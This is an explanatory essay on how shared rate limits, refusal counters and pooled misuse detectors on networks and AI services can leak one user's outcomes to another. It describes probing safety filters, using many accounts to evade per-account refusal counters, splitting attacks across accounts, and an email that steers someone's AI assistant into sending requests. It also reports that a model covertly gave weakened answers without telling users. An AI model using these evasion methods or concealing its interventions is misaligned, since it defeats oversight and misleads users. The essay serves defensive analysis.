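Linux developers again began by adding noise. In *icmp*, Dumazet (2020) changed the number of credits each error used from exactly one to zero, one or two, chosen at random. The average stayed at one, but 50 errors now typically used about six credits more or fewer than 50, which made a difference of one credit hard to see. APNIC says the change reached version 5.10 and all older versions that were still maintained.

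The repair left the shared bucket and the order of the checks unchanged. ISC, which makes the DNS software BIND, warned that random limits would prevent only this one vulnerability. It recommended DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers, because a resolver can then reject a forged answer no matter how the forger learned the port. A year later, *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack* (Man, Zhou and Qian, 2021) reported further side channels and found that about 38% of open resolvers were vulnerable.

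In August 2022, six years after developers made the shared challenge ACK limit random, Dumazet (2022), in *tcp*, turned it off by default, much as he had suggested in 2016. If an administrator turns it back on, each *network namespace* (a part of a Linux machine with its own network settings) now has a separate count, which connections within that namespace still share. The new documentation warns that the limit can allow side-channel attacks and "probably should not be enabled". Each connection keeps its own limit, so one faulty connection still can't send challenge ACKs endlessly.

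The limit on ICMP errors remained, and in August 2024 Man reminded the developers that it still leaked information. Dumazet posted three changes in response. The first rearranged the checks, and the other two gave each network namespace its own bucket.

Dumazet separated checking the shared bucket from deducting its credits. With this change, Linux first checks whether the bucket has any credit, then applies the destination's own limit, and deducts from the bucket only if both allow the message. An error blocked by the destination's limit therefore no longer uses up shared credit. Moving the slower destination check to the front would also have fixed this, but the machine would then have had to look up an address for every packet in a flood. With the bucket check first, it can skip that lookup when the bucket is empty.

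With that change, 50 forged packets in one server's name use about one credit instead of 50. If Ann can test only one port a second, checking all 65,536 takes about 18 hours, while a DNS answer normally arrives in less than a second. The number of credits deducted is also still random, which makes each test less reliable.

The new order still lets one address affect the shared bucket. Whether an error uses a credit now depends partly on whether its destination recently received another error, so an observer could in principle learn something about that destination's own limit from the bucket. Checking an individual limit first can restrict one party's effect on a shared count, but can't eliminate it.

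### What applies to AI services

An AI service can make the same mistake in the order of its checks. Suppose a company has a shared quota and a personal limit for each employee. If the software deducts from the shared quota before it checks Ben's personal limit, he can lower the quota with requests that the service never answers. Deducting after the check keeps his effect within his personal limit. But if refused and accepted requests reduce the quota by different amounts, the change can still show whether the safety filter refused one of his requests.

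Linux could turn off its shared TCP limit because challenge ACKs take little computing power to send and every connection has its own limit. An AI company can't remove a shared limit as easily, because each request uses expensive computing power and the organisation's quota also caps the customer's spending. It can divide an organisation into smaller groups with separate counts, as Linux did with network namespaces, but people within a group still share a count.

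The attacks on Linux worked largely because Ann could forge somebody else's address and create the hidden event herself, as often as she liked. Forged addresses have no direct counterpart on an AI service that checks credentials. To send a request in Ben's name, Ann would need his key, and she would then normally receive the reply and not need a side channel. Without the key, she has to wait for Ben to send a request.

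Ann might be able to cause a request indirectly. For instance, if Ben's AI assistant reads his email automatically, a message from her could lead it to send a request under his credentials. She could influence the request's content, but would have much less control over its exact wording and timing than she had over a forged packet. The success rates from the internet experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often one user of an AI service could learn another's outcomes.

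They are more relevant to people trying to discover whether a filter caught their own requests, because these people don't need to forge anything. But they would still work much more slowly than the SSH experiment, which sent about 5,000 forged packets a second for 44 seconds, or roughly 220,000 in total. At 4,000 requests a minute, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, sending that many would take 55 minutes. Each accepted request would cost money, and all of them would come from an account the provider could suspend.

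Using more accounts could raise the limit, and Man and colleagues did something similar with network addresses. In a test, they asked a home router for 240 addresses and received 234, each with its own allowance of error messages. They could then test 207 ports a second instead of one, without using the shared limit as a side channel, and all 20 of their attacks succeeded. This was a Sybil attack, and it worked because the router gave out new addresses on request.

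## Refusal counters and detectors that pool many users' requests

A Sybil attack also works against an AI service that keeps a separate *refusal counter* for each account, which counts refused or flagged requests and triggers a penalty at a threshold. If the service suspends an account at its fifth refusal in a day, someone with ten accounts can get four refusals on each, or forty a day, without losing an account.

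A single counter for all customers would catch this person at the fifth refusal, but it would also suspend everybody else. Defenders therefore keep a record of what earlier requests contained, regardless of who sent them, and compare each new request only with similar ones. Researchers call a defence that judges a request against stored earlier requests a *stateful detector*.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured what a service misses when it doesn't pool users' requests. They spread hacking exercises over many accounts so that each conversation looked like ordinary engineering work. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attempts a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

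### How a stateful detector works

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that protects image classifiers by catching people searching for an *adversarial example*. This is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Someone who sees only the classifier's answers usually has to search by trial and error, sending a long series of nearly identical images that look suspicious only when considered together.

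The detector first uses a neural network to turn each image into a fingerprint, a short list of numbers. The researchers trained the network to give similar fingerprints to images that look alike. Comparing pixels would work badly, because a slight rotation changes most of them. Fingerprints also take up less space than images, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' pictures.

The detector then finds the few earlier fingerprints from the same sender that are closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the image. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images would trigger a false alarm if someone submitted them all in random order.

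After an alarm, the service can clear the user's history and ban the account, either immediately or after a random number of further requests. The random wait makes it harder for the user to work out which request set off the alarm. Chen and colleagues assumed that each new account requires a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card, so they measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding.

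Because this detector keeps a separate history for each user, it can miss someone who divides the series among many accounts from the start. Blacklight, a detector that Li and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this problem by comparing each image with one shared history of all users' requests.

### Detection against false alarms

A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent images that happen to look alike. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out limits on this trade-off, starting with a simplified detector. It rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags an image if the rounded values exactly match those of an earlier image. The attacker alters an image by adding random noise with standard deviation β. For an image with a single pixel,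 their result is

detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β))(1 − f),

where f is the false-alarm rate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With f at 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 68% of altered copies if β is 0.5, and 38% if β is 1. Accepting false alarms on 10% of honest images raises the second limit only to 44%.

For an image with d pixels, the paper raises the factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) to the power d, which gives the probability that the noise changes every rounded value. But changing one value is enough to avoid an exact match, so the true limit for this detector is lower than the formula suggests.

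Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA on samples of up to a million images. Catching more altered copies always meant more false alarms, and larger alterations made the trade-off worse. But larger alterations also gave the attacker a poorer indication of how to change the image next.

A shared history makes false alarms more likely because the detector compares each request with many more others. Suppose two unrelated honest requests match once in a billion comparisons, and each comparison is independent. A new request would then cause a false alarm about once in a million times against one user's history of 1,000 requests, but almost 10% of the time against a shared history of 100 million. A detector that pools everyone's requests therefore needs a much stricter matching rule.

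Blacklight groups pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so small changes often make no difference. It then slides a window across the binned image, computes a cryptographic hash of each window's contents, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If even one value in a window moves to another bin, that window's hash changes completely. An exact copy therefore matches on every hash, while a different photograph of the same dog normally matches on none.

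### How a pooled detector revealed other people's images

Strict matching against a shared history prevents false alarms, but it also lets one user check what others have sent. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Li and colleagues' detector, which rejects an image if it closely matches an earlier one from any user. Someone who has a copy of a picture can upload it to check whether anyone has already submitted it, and a rejection means that somebody probably has.

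The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They submitted 1,000 images to represent other users' requests and held back another 1,000. Acting as the observer, they then submitted all 2,000 and guessed that an image was in the first group whenever the detector rejected it. Every guess was correct, giving a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 0% and therefore an advantage of one.

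The observer needed only one request per image because the history, unlike a shared counter, has a separate entry for each image, so unrelated uploads don't affect whether an image matches. The observer can be wrong only if the detector mistakes a new image for an old one, which its designers had already tried to make rare. There were no errors on 1,000 held-back images, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

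This works only if Ann already has the picture or a very close copy. She can confirm a guess about what somebody sent, but she can't browse the history, recover an image she has never seen, or learn who sent it. She learns almost nothing from a match on a widely shared photograph, but she could learn a great deal from a match on a medical scan or an unpublished document that only a few people have.

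If Ann tests a picture that nobody has submitted before, the test itself adds the picture to the history, so a second test would match her first. The detector would also reject Ben's upload if he later sent that picture for the first time. Ann could therefore block other people from using an image by sending it before they do, although Debenedetti and colleagues did not test this.

They concluded that privacy conflicts with resistance to Sybil attacks, because a detector needs a shared history of requests to catch someone who uses many accounts, and that history creates the leak. Their experiment shows this clearly for a detector that visibly rejects near-exact copies. Detectors that match more loosely or hide their decisions might reveal less.

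Debenedetti and colleagues argued that the same leak could arise in two other kinds of system. The first detects attempts to copy a model by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. The researchers knew of no such detector that pooled users' requests, but any that did would be vulnerable. The second checks whether a language model wrote a text by searching a record of everything the model has produced. Anyone who can use such a system can check whether the model gave that text to another user, as the designers of one had already acknowledged.

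### Pooled detectors for language models

Debenedetti and colleagues' 2023 result concerns image classifiers. No one seems to have published a test of the same leak in a detector that protects a language model. But researchers have since built language-model detectors that pool requests, and their designs suggest what an observer might learn.

Brown and colleagues' monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and places it in a cluster of similar conversations from any account. If the conversation is suspicious enough, or the cluster contains enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same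 false-alarm rate, a monitor that read conversations separately caught 55%.

This kind of clustering would probably reveal less about an individual request than Blacklight's exact matching does. A refusal might mean that other people had recently sent suspicious requests on a related topic, but it wouldn't confirm that anyone had sent a particular text. The additional review also takes time, but Brown and colleagues found almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests. An unusually slow reply could therefore be a sign that the request had landed in a suspicious cluster, though a weak one, because language models' response times vary for many other reasons.

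Looser matching raises more false alarms about people with innocent reasons to ask about the same topic. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would affect about 400 of the harmless ones. An earlier version of the monitor did worse because ambiguous examples stayed in its clusters for too long and kept causing false alarms.

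*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for services that can't tell their users apart. The detector stores every request with the decision it made. If a new request means almost the same as an old one, the detector repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses a second neural network, trained to recognise the parts of a divided harmful task, and blocks the new request if that network places it close enough to any earlier one. The detector blocked part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

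TwinGate therefore accepts a repeat of somebody else's accepted request, just as it would accept a new and harmless one, so the simple test that worked on the image detector doesn't work here. A block could reveal more. If Ann knew that TwinGate would accept a request when its history was empty, she could infer from a block that somebody had sent something related, or that TwinGate had already blocked a near-identical request. But she would need a good idea of how the detector behaves without other people's traffic, which is hard to establish on a live service.

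TwinGate can block a request because of a single similar stored request. Requiring two or three would stop a single stranger's request from changing Ann's outcome, but in its designers' test, the share of harmful tasks caught fell from 77% with one stored request to 73% with two and 51% with three.

The benefit of pooling for language models is uncertain. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences, including versions of TwinGate and Brown's monitor. None reliably stopped misuse across unconnected accounts while keeping false blocks within the study's limits.

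### OpenAI's penalties for organisations and end users

A provider can avoid some of these problems if it knows which requests come from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a defender can follow each user through a stable account and block that user without affecting anyone else. But *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), a study of timing leaks in shared AI systems, notes that products built on a language model generally send all their users' requests through the developer's API key. Unless the developer labels the requests by user, the provider can't tell those users apart.

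OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers label requests with a *safety identifier*, a string that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a hash of the person's username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. For people who haven't logged in, the developer can use a session ID.

The identifier affects who loses access when OpenAI detects misuse. Under the general process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, classifiers assign each request a risk level. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

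When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that person's safety identifier. Every later request with that identifier returns an "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access.

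The rules for hacking-related requests are different. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The entire organisation may lose access if it hasn't supplied safety identifiers. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The guide refers to a seven-day period and tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. It also says the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

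If OpenAI has agreed not to retain an organisation's data, it may also return "cyber_policy" for a single suspicious request, sometimes after the reply has begun. The code can therefore mean either that OpenAI has blocked one request or that it has restricted the user or organisation.

Services can also penalise accounts by delaying their requests. OpenAI says that when an account sends many potentially risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, it may run extra checks on all of that account's requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks. New risky activity can extend the period of extra checks.

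### What a colleague could infer

These rules suggest several ways one person's activity could become visible to another. The table shows what follows from OpenAI's documents. Nobody appears to have demonstrated any of these leaks on OpenAI's service.

| Penalty | Who feels it | What another user could infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks one request | The sender | Nothing, unless the block also changes a shared counter or bill |
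| Extra checks on an account | Everyone who uses the account | Somebody recently sent many requests that looked risky |
| Temporary cyber restriction, no safety identifiers | Possibly the whole organisation | Somebody's activity crossed a cybersecurity threshold |
| Blocked safety identifier | Everyone who shares the identifier | OpenAI was confident that somebody using it had broken the rules |
| Organisation loses access after warnings | The whole organisation | The organisation kept sending high-risk requests |

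Suppose Ann and Ben work for a small company that supplies no safety identifiers. Ann asks a model to tidy up a spreadsheet and receives a "cyber_policy" error. Her request had nothing to do with hacking, so OpenAI has probably restricted the organisation because of someone else's requests. If Ben is her only colleague, she can infer that the requests were his. In a company of fifty, she would have 49 candidates, but she could narrow the list if she knew that only one of them worked in security.

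Even in the two-person company, Ann doesn't learn what Ben asked or which of his requests crossed the threshold. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for its thresholds, and warnings or human review may come between the activity and the penalty. The penalty also doesn't show that Ben did anything wrong, because his work may have been legitimate. A shared penalty is a much less precise signal than a rejected image in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiment, but it lasts longer and Ann doesn't have to look for it.

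A colleague with administrative access may learn more. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes automatic alerts about AI agents that may have misunderstood their instructions. Someone who can manage a project's alerts can receive those about its API traffic, while only a workspace owner can set them up for ChatGPT. The alerts show that access to safety records can differ greatly within one organisation, though they don't concern bans for misuse.

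End users of a chatbot couldn't tell a safety penalty from an ordinary fault unless the developer displayed OpenAI's error message unchanged.

### When one user's requests cut off everyone else

Innocent users can lose access under a shared penalty even if they learn nothing from it. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer of an app with thousands of public users reported a warning about policy violations. The developer did not check every message before sending it to OpenAI, because that would have slowed the app. They thought it might take more than 14 days to find and fix the problem, and feared losing their customised models in the meantime. Another forum user suggested labelling requests by end user, so that OpenAI might be less likely to block the entire account.

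If a warning doesn't identify a request or a user, a developer with thousands of customers has little information to help find the person responsible before the deadline. In another forum post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complained that neither a warning nor the reply to an appeal had identified the prompt that caused the warning. Each post gives only one person's side, and neither shows how often this happens.

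False alarms also add up when many people share a refusal counter. Suppose a product has 5,000 honest users and the filter wrongly flags each of them once every 1,000 weeks on average. Together they average five false flags a week. If the mistakes are independent, a shared counter with a weekly threshold of five will trigger a penalty in about 56% of weeks. With separate counters, the chance that any of these users would collect five false flags in a week is negligible.

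False flags are unlikely to be independent. A security researcher who sends similar legitimate requests every day could collect five from their own requests alone. Separate counters would still confine the penalty to that researcher.

A provider could instead raise the shared threshold for products with more users. At 50 flags a week, the 5,000 honest users would almost never trigger the penalty by accident. But a single person could then collect dozens of refusals before the provider reacted, which is what the counter was meant to prevent.

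An organisation-wide penalty also gives a malicious user a way to harm a product. If the developer supplies no identifiers, one person who keeps sending prohibited requests could cause everyone else to lose access. The attack works even if every request is refused, because refused requests count towards the penalty. OpenAI's warnings give the developer some time to respond, and its documents describe no case of deliberate sabotage.

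Safety identifiers reduce this risk only if each person has one identifier that nobody else shares. If a school gives a whole class one login and the developer derives the identifier from it, one pupil could get the whole class blocked, and OpenAI would have no way to reverse the block. If the developer uses a new session number for each visit, a blocked person can return with a different identifier. OpenAI may then see what look like many separate users breaking its rules, and could still penalise the organisation.

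## What a shared signal adds for someone probing a safety filter

Someone probing a safety filter learns nothing more from a shared quota counter if the service has already shown them the refusal, as most AI services do. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) gave 12 AI models simulated office tasks to test whether they would act without permission. Safety filters at Anthropic and Google ended ten of the 13,500 runs, and all ten blocks were obvious. Anthropic's API returned a refusal marker with the category "cyber", and Google's Gemini models returned a message that Gemini's filters had blocked the request.

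More generally, a shared signal can add only as much information as the reply leaves uncertain. Suppose several outcomes produce the same reply, and a fraction q of those replies are really refusals. The remaining uncertainty about whether the filter refused the request, measured in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit, and H(q) reaches that maximum when q is one half. When the reply states the refusal, q is 1 and H(q) is 0, so no counter can add information.

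### What the reply leaves uncertain

A chatbot may show the same apology for a refusal and for a technical failure. Suppose technical faults stop one request in a hundred, and the filter refuses one in a thousand of an honest user's requests but half of a prober's. When the honest user sees the apology, there is about a 9% chance that the filter refused the request. For the prober the chance is about 98%, so a shared counter can add at most 0.14 bits of information. The apology therefore conceals refusals from honest users but hides very little from the prober, who could also rule out most faults by trying again later.

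Some providers' error codes don't always distinguish refusals from badly formed requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek often returned refusals as "invalid request" errors even when the request was correctly formatted. The accompanying message, "Content Exists Risk", still gave the reason. But if a product passes on only the error type, its end users can't tell whether the request was refused or badly formed.

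Someone probing the filter is less sure what caused a refusal if the same apology also appears when the model itself refuses or when the developer has ruled out the topic. They could tell whether the safety filter was responsible by checking a counter that only the filter affects, such as the quota of a model used only for Anthropic's fallback. End users who can't see that quota may still notice a delay, because Anthropic says the wait for the first part of a streamed reply includes the attempt that the classifier declined.

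A service can also hide that a filter intervened. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Users can easily miss this kind of intervention. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user described a request that Anthropic had openly moved to an older model. The older model's work was so good that the user would not have noticed the switch without being told. If a quota or bill had changed whenever Anthropic's hidden limits applied, users could have detected the limits even when the answers showed no sign of them. There seems to be no report of this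 happening, and Anthropic announced a day after the release that it would make the limits visible.

Delayed enforcement also hides whether an answered request has counted against the account. OpenAI tracks risky requests over days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions analysing patterns of misuse after the event. A prober may learn about a flag only when a warning or ban arrives, perhaps a week and several hundred requests later, and can't tell which requests caused it. A signal that changes as soon as the service flags a request would remove that protection.

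OpenAI runs extra checks on an account after many risky requests, and these checks could act as a shared signal. OpenAI planned to apply them across ChatGPT and Codex, so activity in one could slow down the other. A defender therefore has to look for the effect in every product on the account, including those that were never probed.

A shared signal can also reveal a refusal on another person's account. If Ann writes an email that leads Ben's AI assistant to send a request, the reply goes to the assistant, not to Ann. A counter that Ann and Ben share may be her only way of learning whether the filter stopped the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on a security design for AI agents, describes a similar problem with error messages. If an error occurs only when a secret meets some condition, each run leaks one bit to anyone who can see whether there was an error. A defender needs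 to know who can see any change that follows a refusal. Pooled detectors and organisation-wide penalties can make that group much larger than the group who can read the reply.

### What one bit is worth

Suppose an office printer refuses any document above a secret page limit, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,024. Ann sends a 513-page document. Either result rules out half of the possible limits. Each further test can halve the remaining possibilities, so she can find the exact limit in ten tests in all.

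A sequence of k noiseless yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, because only 2^k such sequences exist. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and twenty about a million. A filter's yes-or-no answers alone can be enough to guide an attack on it.

Ann reaches this maximum only because the possible limits are in order and she can choose documents that the printer is equally likely to accept or refuse. A safety filter has no single limit like the printer's page limit, and requests can differ in many ways. Most answers are also predictable. If a filter refuses one request in a thousand, the answer to a typical request carries only about 0.011 bits, so about 88 such answers carry as much information as one of Ann's. A prober can learn more per answer by choosing requests whose outcome is harder to predict, but about half of those will be refused.

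A company that shows its users the category of each refusal already gives them more information than a shared yes-or-no refusal counter could. Anthropic's refusals carry one of five named categories or none, so, counting acceptance, each request has seven possible results and can reveal up to 2.8 bits. Ten requests could distinguish up to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possibilities.

### What an answer costs the prober

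The table shows how the effort of probing the filter changes when a shared counter is the only signal left. It uses the earlier example of a busy account, on which other people send about 100 requests per cycle and the filter refuses one in a thousand. An answer counts as reliable if it gives an advantage of about 0.9.

| What the prober can see | What the counter adds | Probes for one reliable answer | Refusals recorded if the filter refuses every probe |
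|---|---|---|---|
| A clear refusal and any counter | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Only a counter of refusals | A reliable answer | 1 | 1 |
| Only a counter of accepted requests | A reliable answer after averaging | About 1,080 | About 1,080 |
| Only a counter that charges every request alike | Nothing | No number is enough | All of them |

Hiding the reply therefore achieves little if the prober can read a counter that records only refusals. With a counter of accepted requests, the prober needs so many probes that penalties become the main obstacle. If the service suspends an account at its fifth refusal in a day, each account can collect only four a day without being suspended, so collecting 1,080 refusals would take 270 accounts for a day, or one account for 270 days. Fees are a smaller obstacle, since even xAI's five-cent charge per prohibited request would total only $54.

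Mistakes also accumulate. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten are all correct is about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the prober would need about 2,600 probes per answer instead of 1,080.

These figures assume that the filter always makes the same decision about the same request. Eight of the ten blocks that Zhao and Lin recorded occurred on a single task. Gemini 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each hit a block in all three runs on it, but Claude Opus 5.5 hit one in only two of three. All eight blocks came at the start of a run, before the AI agent had used any tools, so Anthropic's filter seems to have treated almost identical requests differently. If so, averaging over many probes would show how often the filter refuses a request, but not what it will do next time.

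Delay slows a prober's search if each probe depends on the last answer. If each answer arrives only through a weekly penalty, ten answers take ten weeks, and the filter may change in the meantime. For example, Anthropic introduced an improved cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 about three weeks after the model's first release. It then announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anything a prober had learned about the biology filter's boundary would have been largely out of date.

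Even an accurate answer may be less useful to a prober than it seems. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request that the filter only just allows is therefore probably one that Anthropic would not mind answering, and the dangerous requests that the filter exists to stop may be far from that boundary.

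### The missing experiment

No public study seems to have shown that a shared limit or refusal counter on a deployed AI service revealed a hidden filter decision. The figures in the table come from a simple counter model and assumed traffic, so they can't show how large the leak is on any real service.

The closest study of an AI service's shared records is *Cooldown Landmines* (2026), which examined LiteLLM, software that passes customers' requests on to AI models. After failures on a model deployment, LiteLLM temporarily stops using it, which is called a cooldown. One customer's failures could trigger a cooldown that visibly affected another customer, whose requests went to a fallback model in 54 of 60 test cases. The failures the study describes include rate-limit rejections but not decisions by a safety filter, and it leaves the effects in production systems for later work.

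Researchers have measured other leaks between users of AI services more thoroughly. *Mirage* (2026) tested attacks on shared prompt caches, which let a model start its reply sooner if somebody has already sent the same text. Without a defence, one attack succeeded 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 6.2% of the time on a much smaller model whose replies showed a smaller timing difference. These attacks try to recover what another user wrote, and their success depends on the hardware and the model, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone could infer a filter's decisions from a quota.

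Anthropic's rules in June 2026 would have allowed a direct test, because refusals before any output did not yet count against the quota. Nobody seems to have published such a test before Anthropic changed the rule, and Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the change. Researchers may have had little interest in inferring refusals that the API already showed to the sender, or providers may have run the tests privately. The lack of published results isn't good evidence that these counters are safe, and it leaves unclear how often the leak matters in practice.

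A company could measure the leak on its own product without attacking anyone. It would send requests with known outcomes from one test account, record what a second account could see, and calculate the advantage.

### Whether to show refusals

The main argument for clear refusals is that most people who receive them are probably honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter refuses every malicious request and one in 1,000 honest ones. About ten of every eleven refusals then go to honest users. A large safety margin raises that share further.

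These users can act on a refusal only if they know it happened. They can then narrow the request, use another model or complain. OpenAI asks people who report a repeated mistake to include the exact safety message. Developers also need to know about refusals, and Anthropic warns them that software that checks only for errors will miss one.

Anthropic has also argued for hiding refusals. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation of the hidden limits on Fable 5: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, and Anthropic said that with a hidden safeguard it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and wrongly flag very few honest requests. When it made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while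 it refined the classifiers.

Ambiguity can therefore help defenders and also some honest users, because a narrower filter affects fewer of them. But those it does affect are worse off, since a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it and has no reason to look for help elsewhere. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the company's promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model and that the API would give a reason.

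Clear refusals seem the better choice for most services. They help honest users every time, and a bland apology hides little from a prober whose requests the filter often refuses. Clear refusals also make a shared counter useless to the sender, although the sender's colleagues may still learn something from it.

A service can tell a user that it refused a request without fully explaining why. OpenAI's notice "This content can't be shown" makes it clear that the reply isn't coming but, unlike some older notices, doesn't name a category. A service can also keep secret how many flags an account has and how many lead to a ban, which an honest user rarely needs to know. A shared counter that changes with every flag would reveal both numbers.

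## Separating counters and charging every outcome alike

A service can stop a counter from revealing one person's outcomes to others by giving each person a separate counter, or by deducting the same amount whatever the safety filter decides. Both defences remove the cause of the leak, so an observer gains nothing by repeating the test. But both use up capacity, and separate counters do not stop users from learning about their own requests.

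### Choosing who shares a counter

An AI service can set a separate allowance for each session, end user, tenant or organisation. A session is the smallest scope, meaning one conversation or login, and one end user can have many sessions. A tenant can have many end users, for example if it is a team with its own key to a company's AI gateway (software that passes requests on to AI models). The organisation holds the account with the AI provider and may contain many tenants.

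| One counter for each | Who can learn a person's outcomes from it | What it takes to get a new counter |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Only someone using the same session | Starting a new conversation |
| End user | Only that person, in any session | Another account, which may need a phone number or payment card |
| Tenant | Everyone on the same team | Another key, usually from an administrator |
| Organisation | Everyone in the organisation, and its customers if they notice the effects | Another account with the provider |

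A per-session limit does little to control abuse because anyone can start a new session. If the service blocks a session at its fifth refusal, someone who starts a new session after every fourth refusal never reaches the limit. The prober in the earlier example, who needed 270 accounts to finish in a day, would instead need only 270 sessions, which are free.

Even per-account limits offer limited protection. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes software that can spread requests over several accounts, so that each request draws on a different allowance, and a program that turns ChatGPT's anonymous conversations into an API. A session limit can still catch accidental overuse, such as a program stuck in a loop.

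Giving each end user a separate counter hides their outcomes from everyone else and makes it harder for them to start again with a clean count. But the provider has to know which requests come from the same person, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety identifiers. Separate counters also miss a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many users.

Giving each team in an organisation its own counter reduces the number of people who can watch it, but each reading reveals more. On the account where other people send about 100 requests per cycle, one reading of a counter of accepted requests gives an advantage of 0.04. In a team whose other members send about ten, the advantage rises to 0.13, and the repeats needed for a reliable answer fall from about 1,080 to 108. Colleagues on other teams learn nothing, but Ben may be more worried about his own teammates.

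Separate counters also waste capacity, because nobody can use what others leave. Suppose 50 people each send an average of 20 requests a minute, at random and independently. A shared limit of about 1,100 a minute would be enough 99.9% of the time. With separate limits, each person would need about 34 a minute for the same reliability, or 1,700 in total. The service could save the difference by letting people borrow unused allowance, but the amount left to borrow would reveal how much other people had used.

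### When one tenant's failures reroute another

Separate quotas are not enough if requests also change another shared record. *Cooldown Landmines* measured this in the LiteLLM gateway, where a company can give each tenant its own key and quota while all tenants use the same *deployments*, the model endpoints that answer requests. The tenants also share LiteLLM's cooldown records, which last five seconds by default. Sharing these records is useful if a deployment is really broken, because the other tenants don't each have to discover the fault.

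But some failures concern only one tenant. Suppose Ann's team and Ben's team are tenants of the same LiteLLM gateway. Ann's team uses up its own quota, then sends a request whose metadata names a deployment that Ben's team relies on. LiteLLM rejects the request with error 429 without contacting the deployment, but its failure-handling code treats the error as a problem with the deployment and writes a cooldown record.

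In the experiment, one such request for each of two main deployments was enough to send the other tenant to a fallback. Requests with missing or unknown names had no effect. The researchers supplied the names themselves and did not measure how hard they are to discover, though a LiteLLM response header can reveal one.

Ordinary requests could cause the same problem. In another test, each tenant could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main deployments could handle only a combined 12. One tenant sent 14 requests, all within its quota, and the resulting cooldown moved the other tenant from a deployment labelled "US" to one labelled "EU". A company that must keep its data in one region would then have to choose between breaking that rule and losing service.

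The cooldown could also last longer than the shortage that caused it. With a 15-second cooldown, the deployments had free capacity three, six and nine seconds after the burst, but LiteLLM still refused the other tenant's requests.

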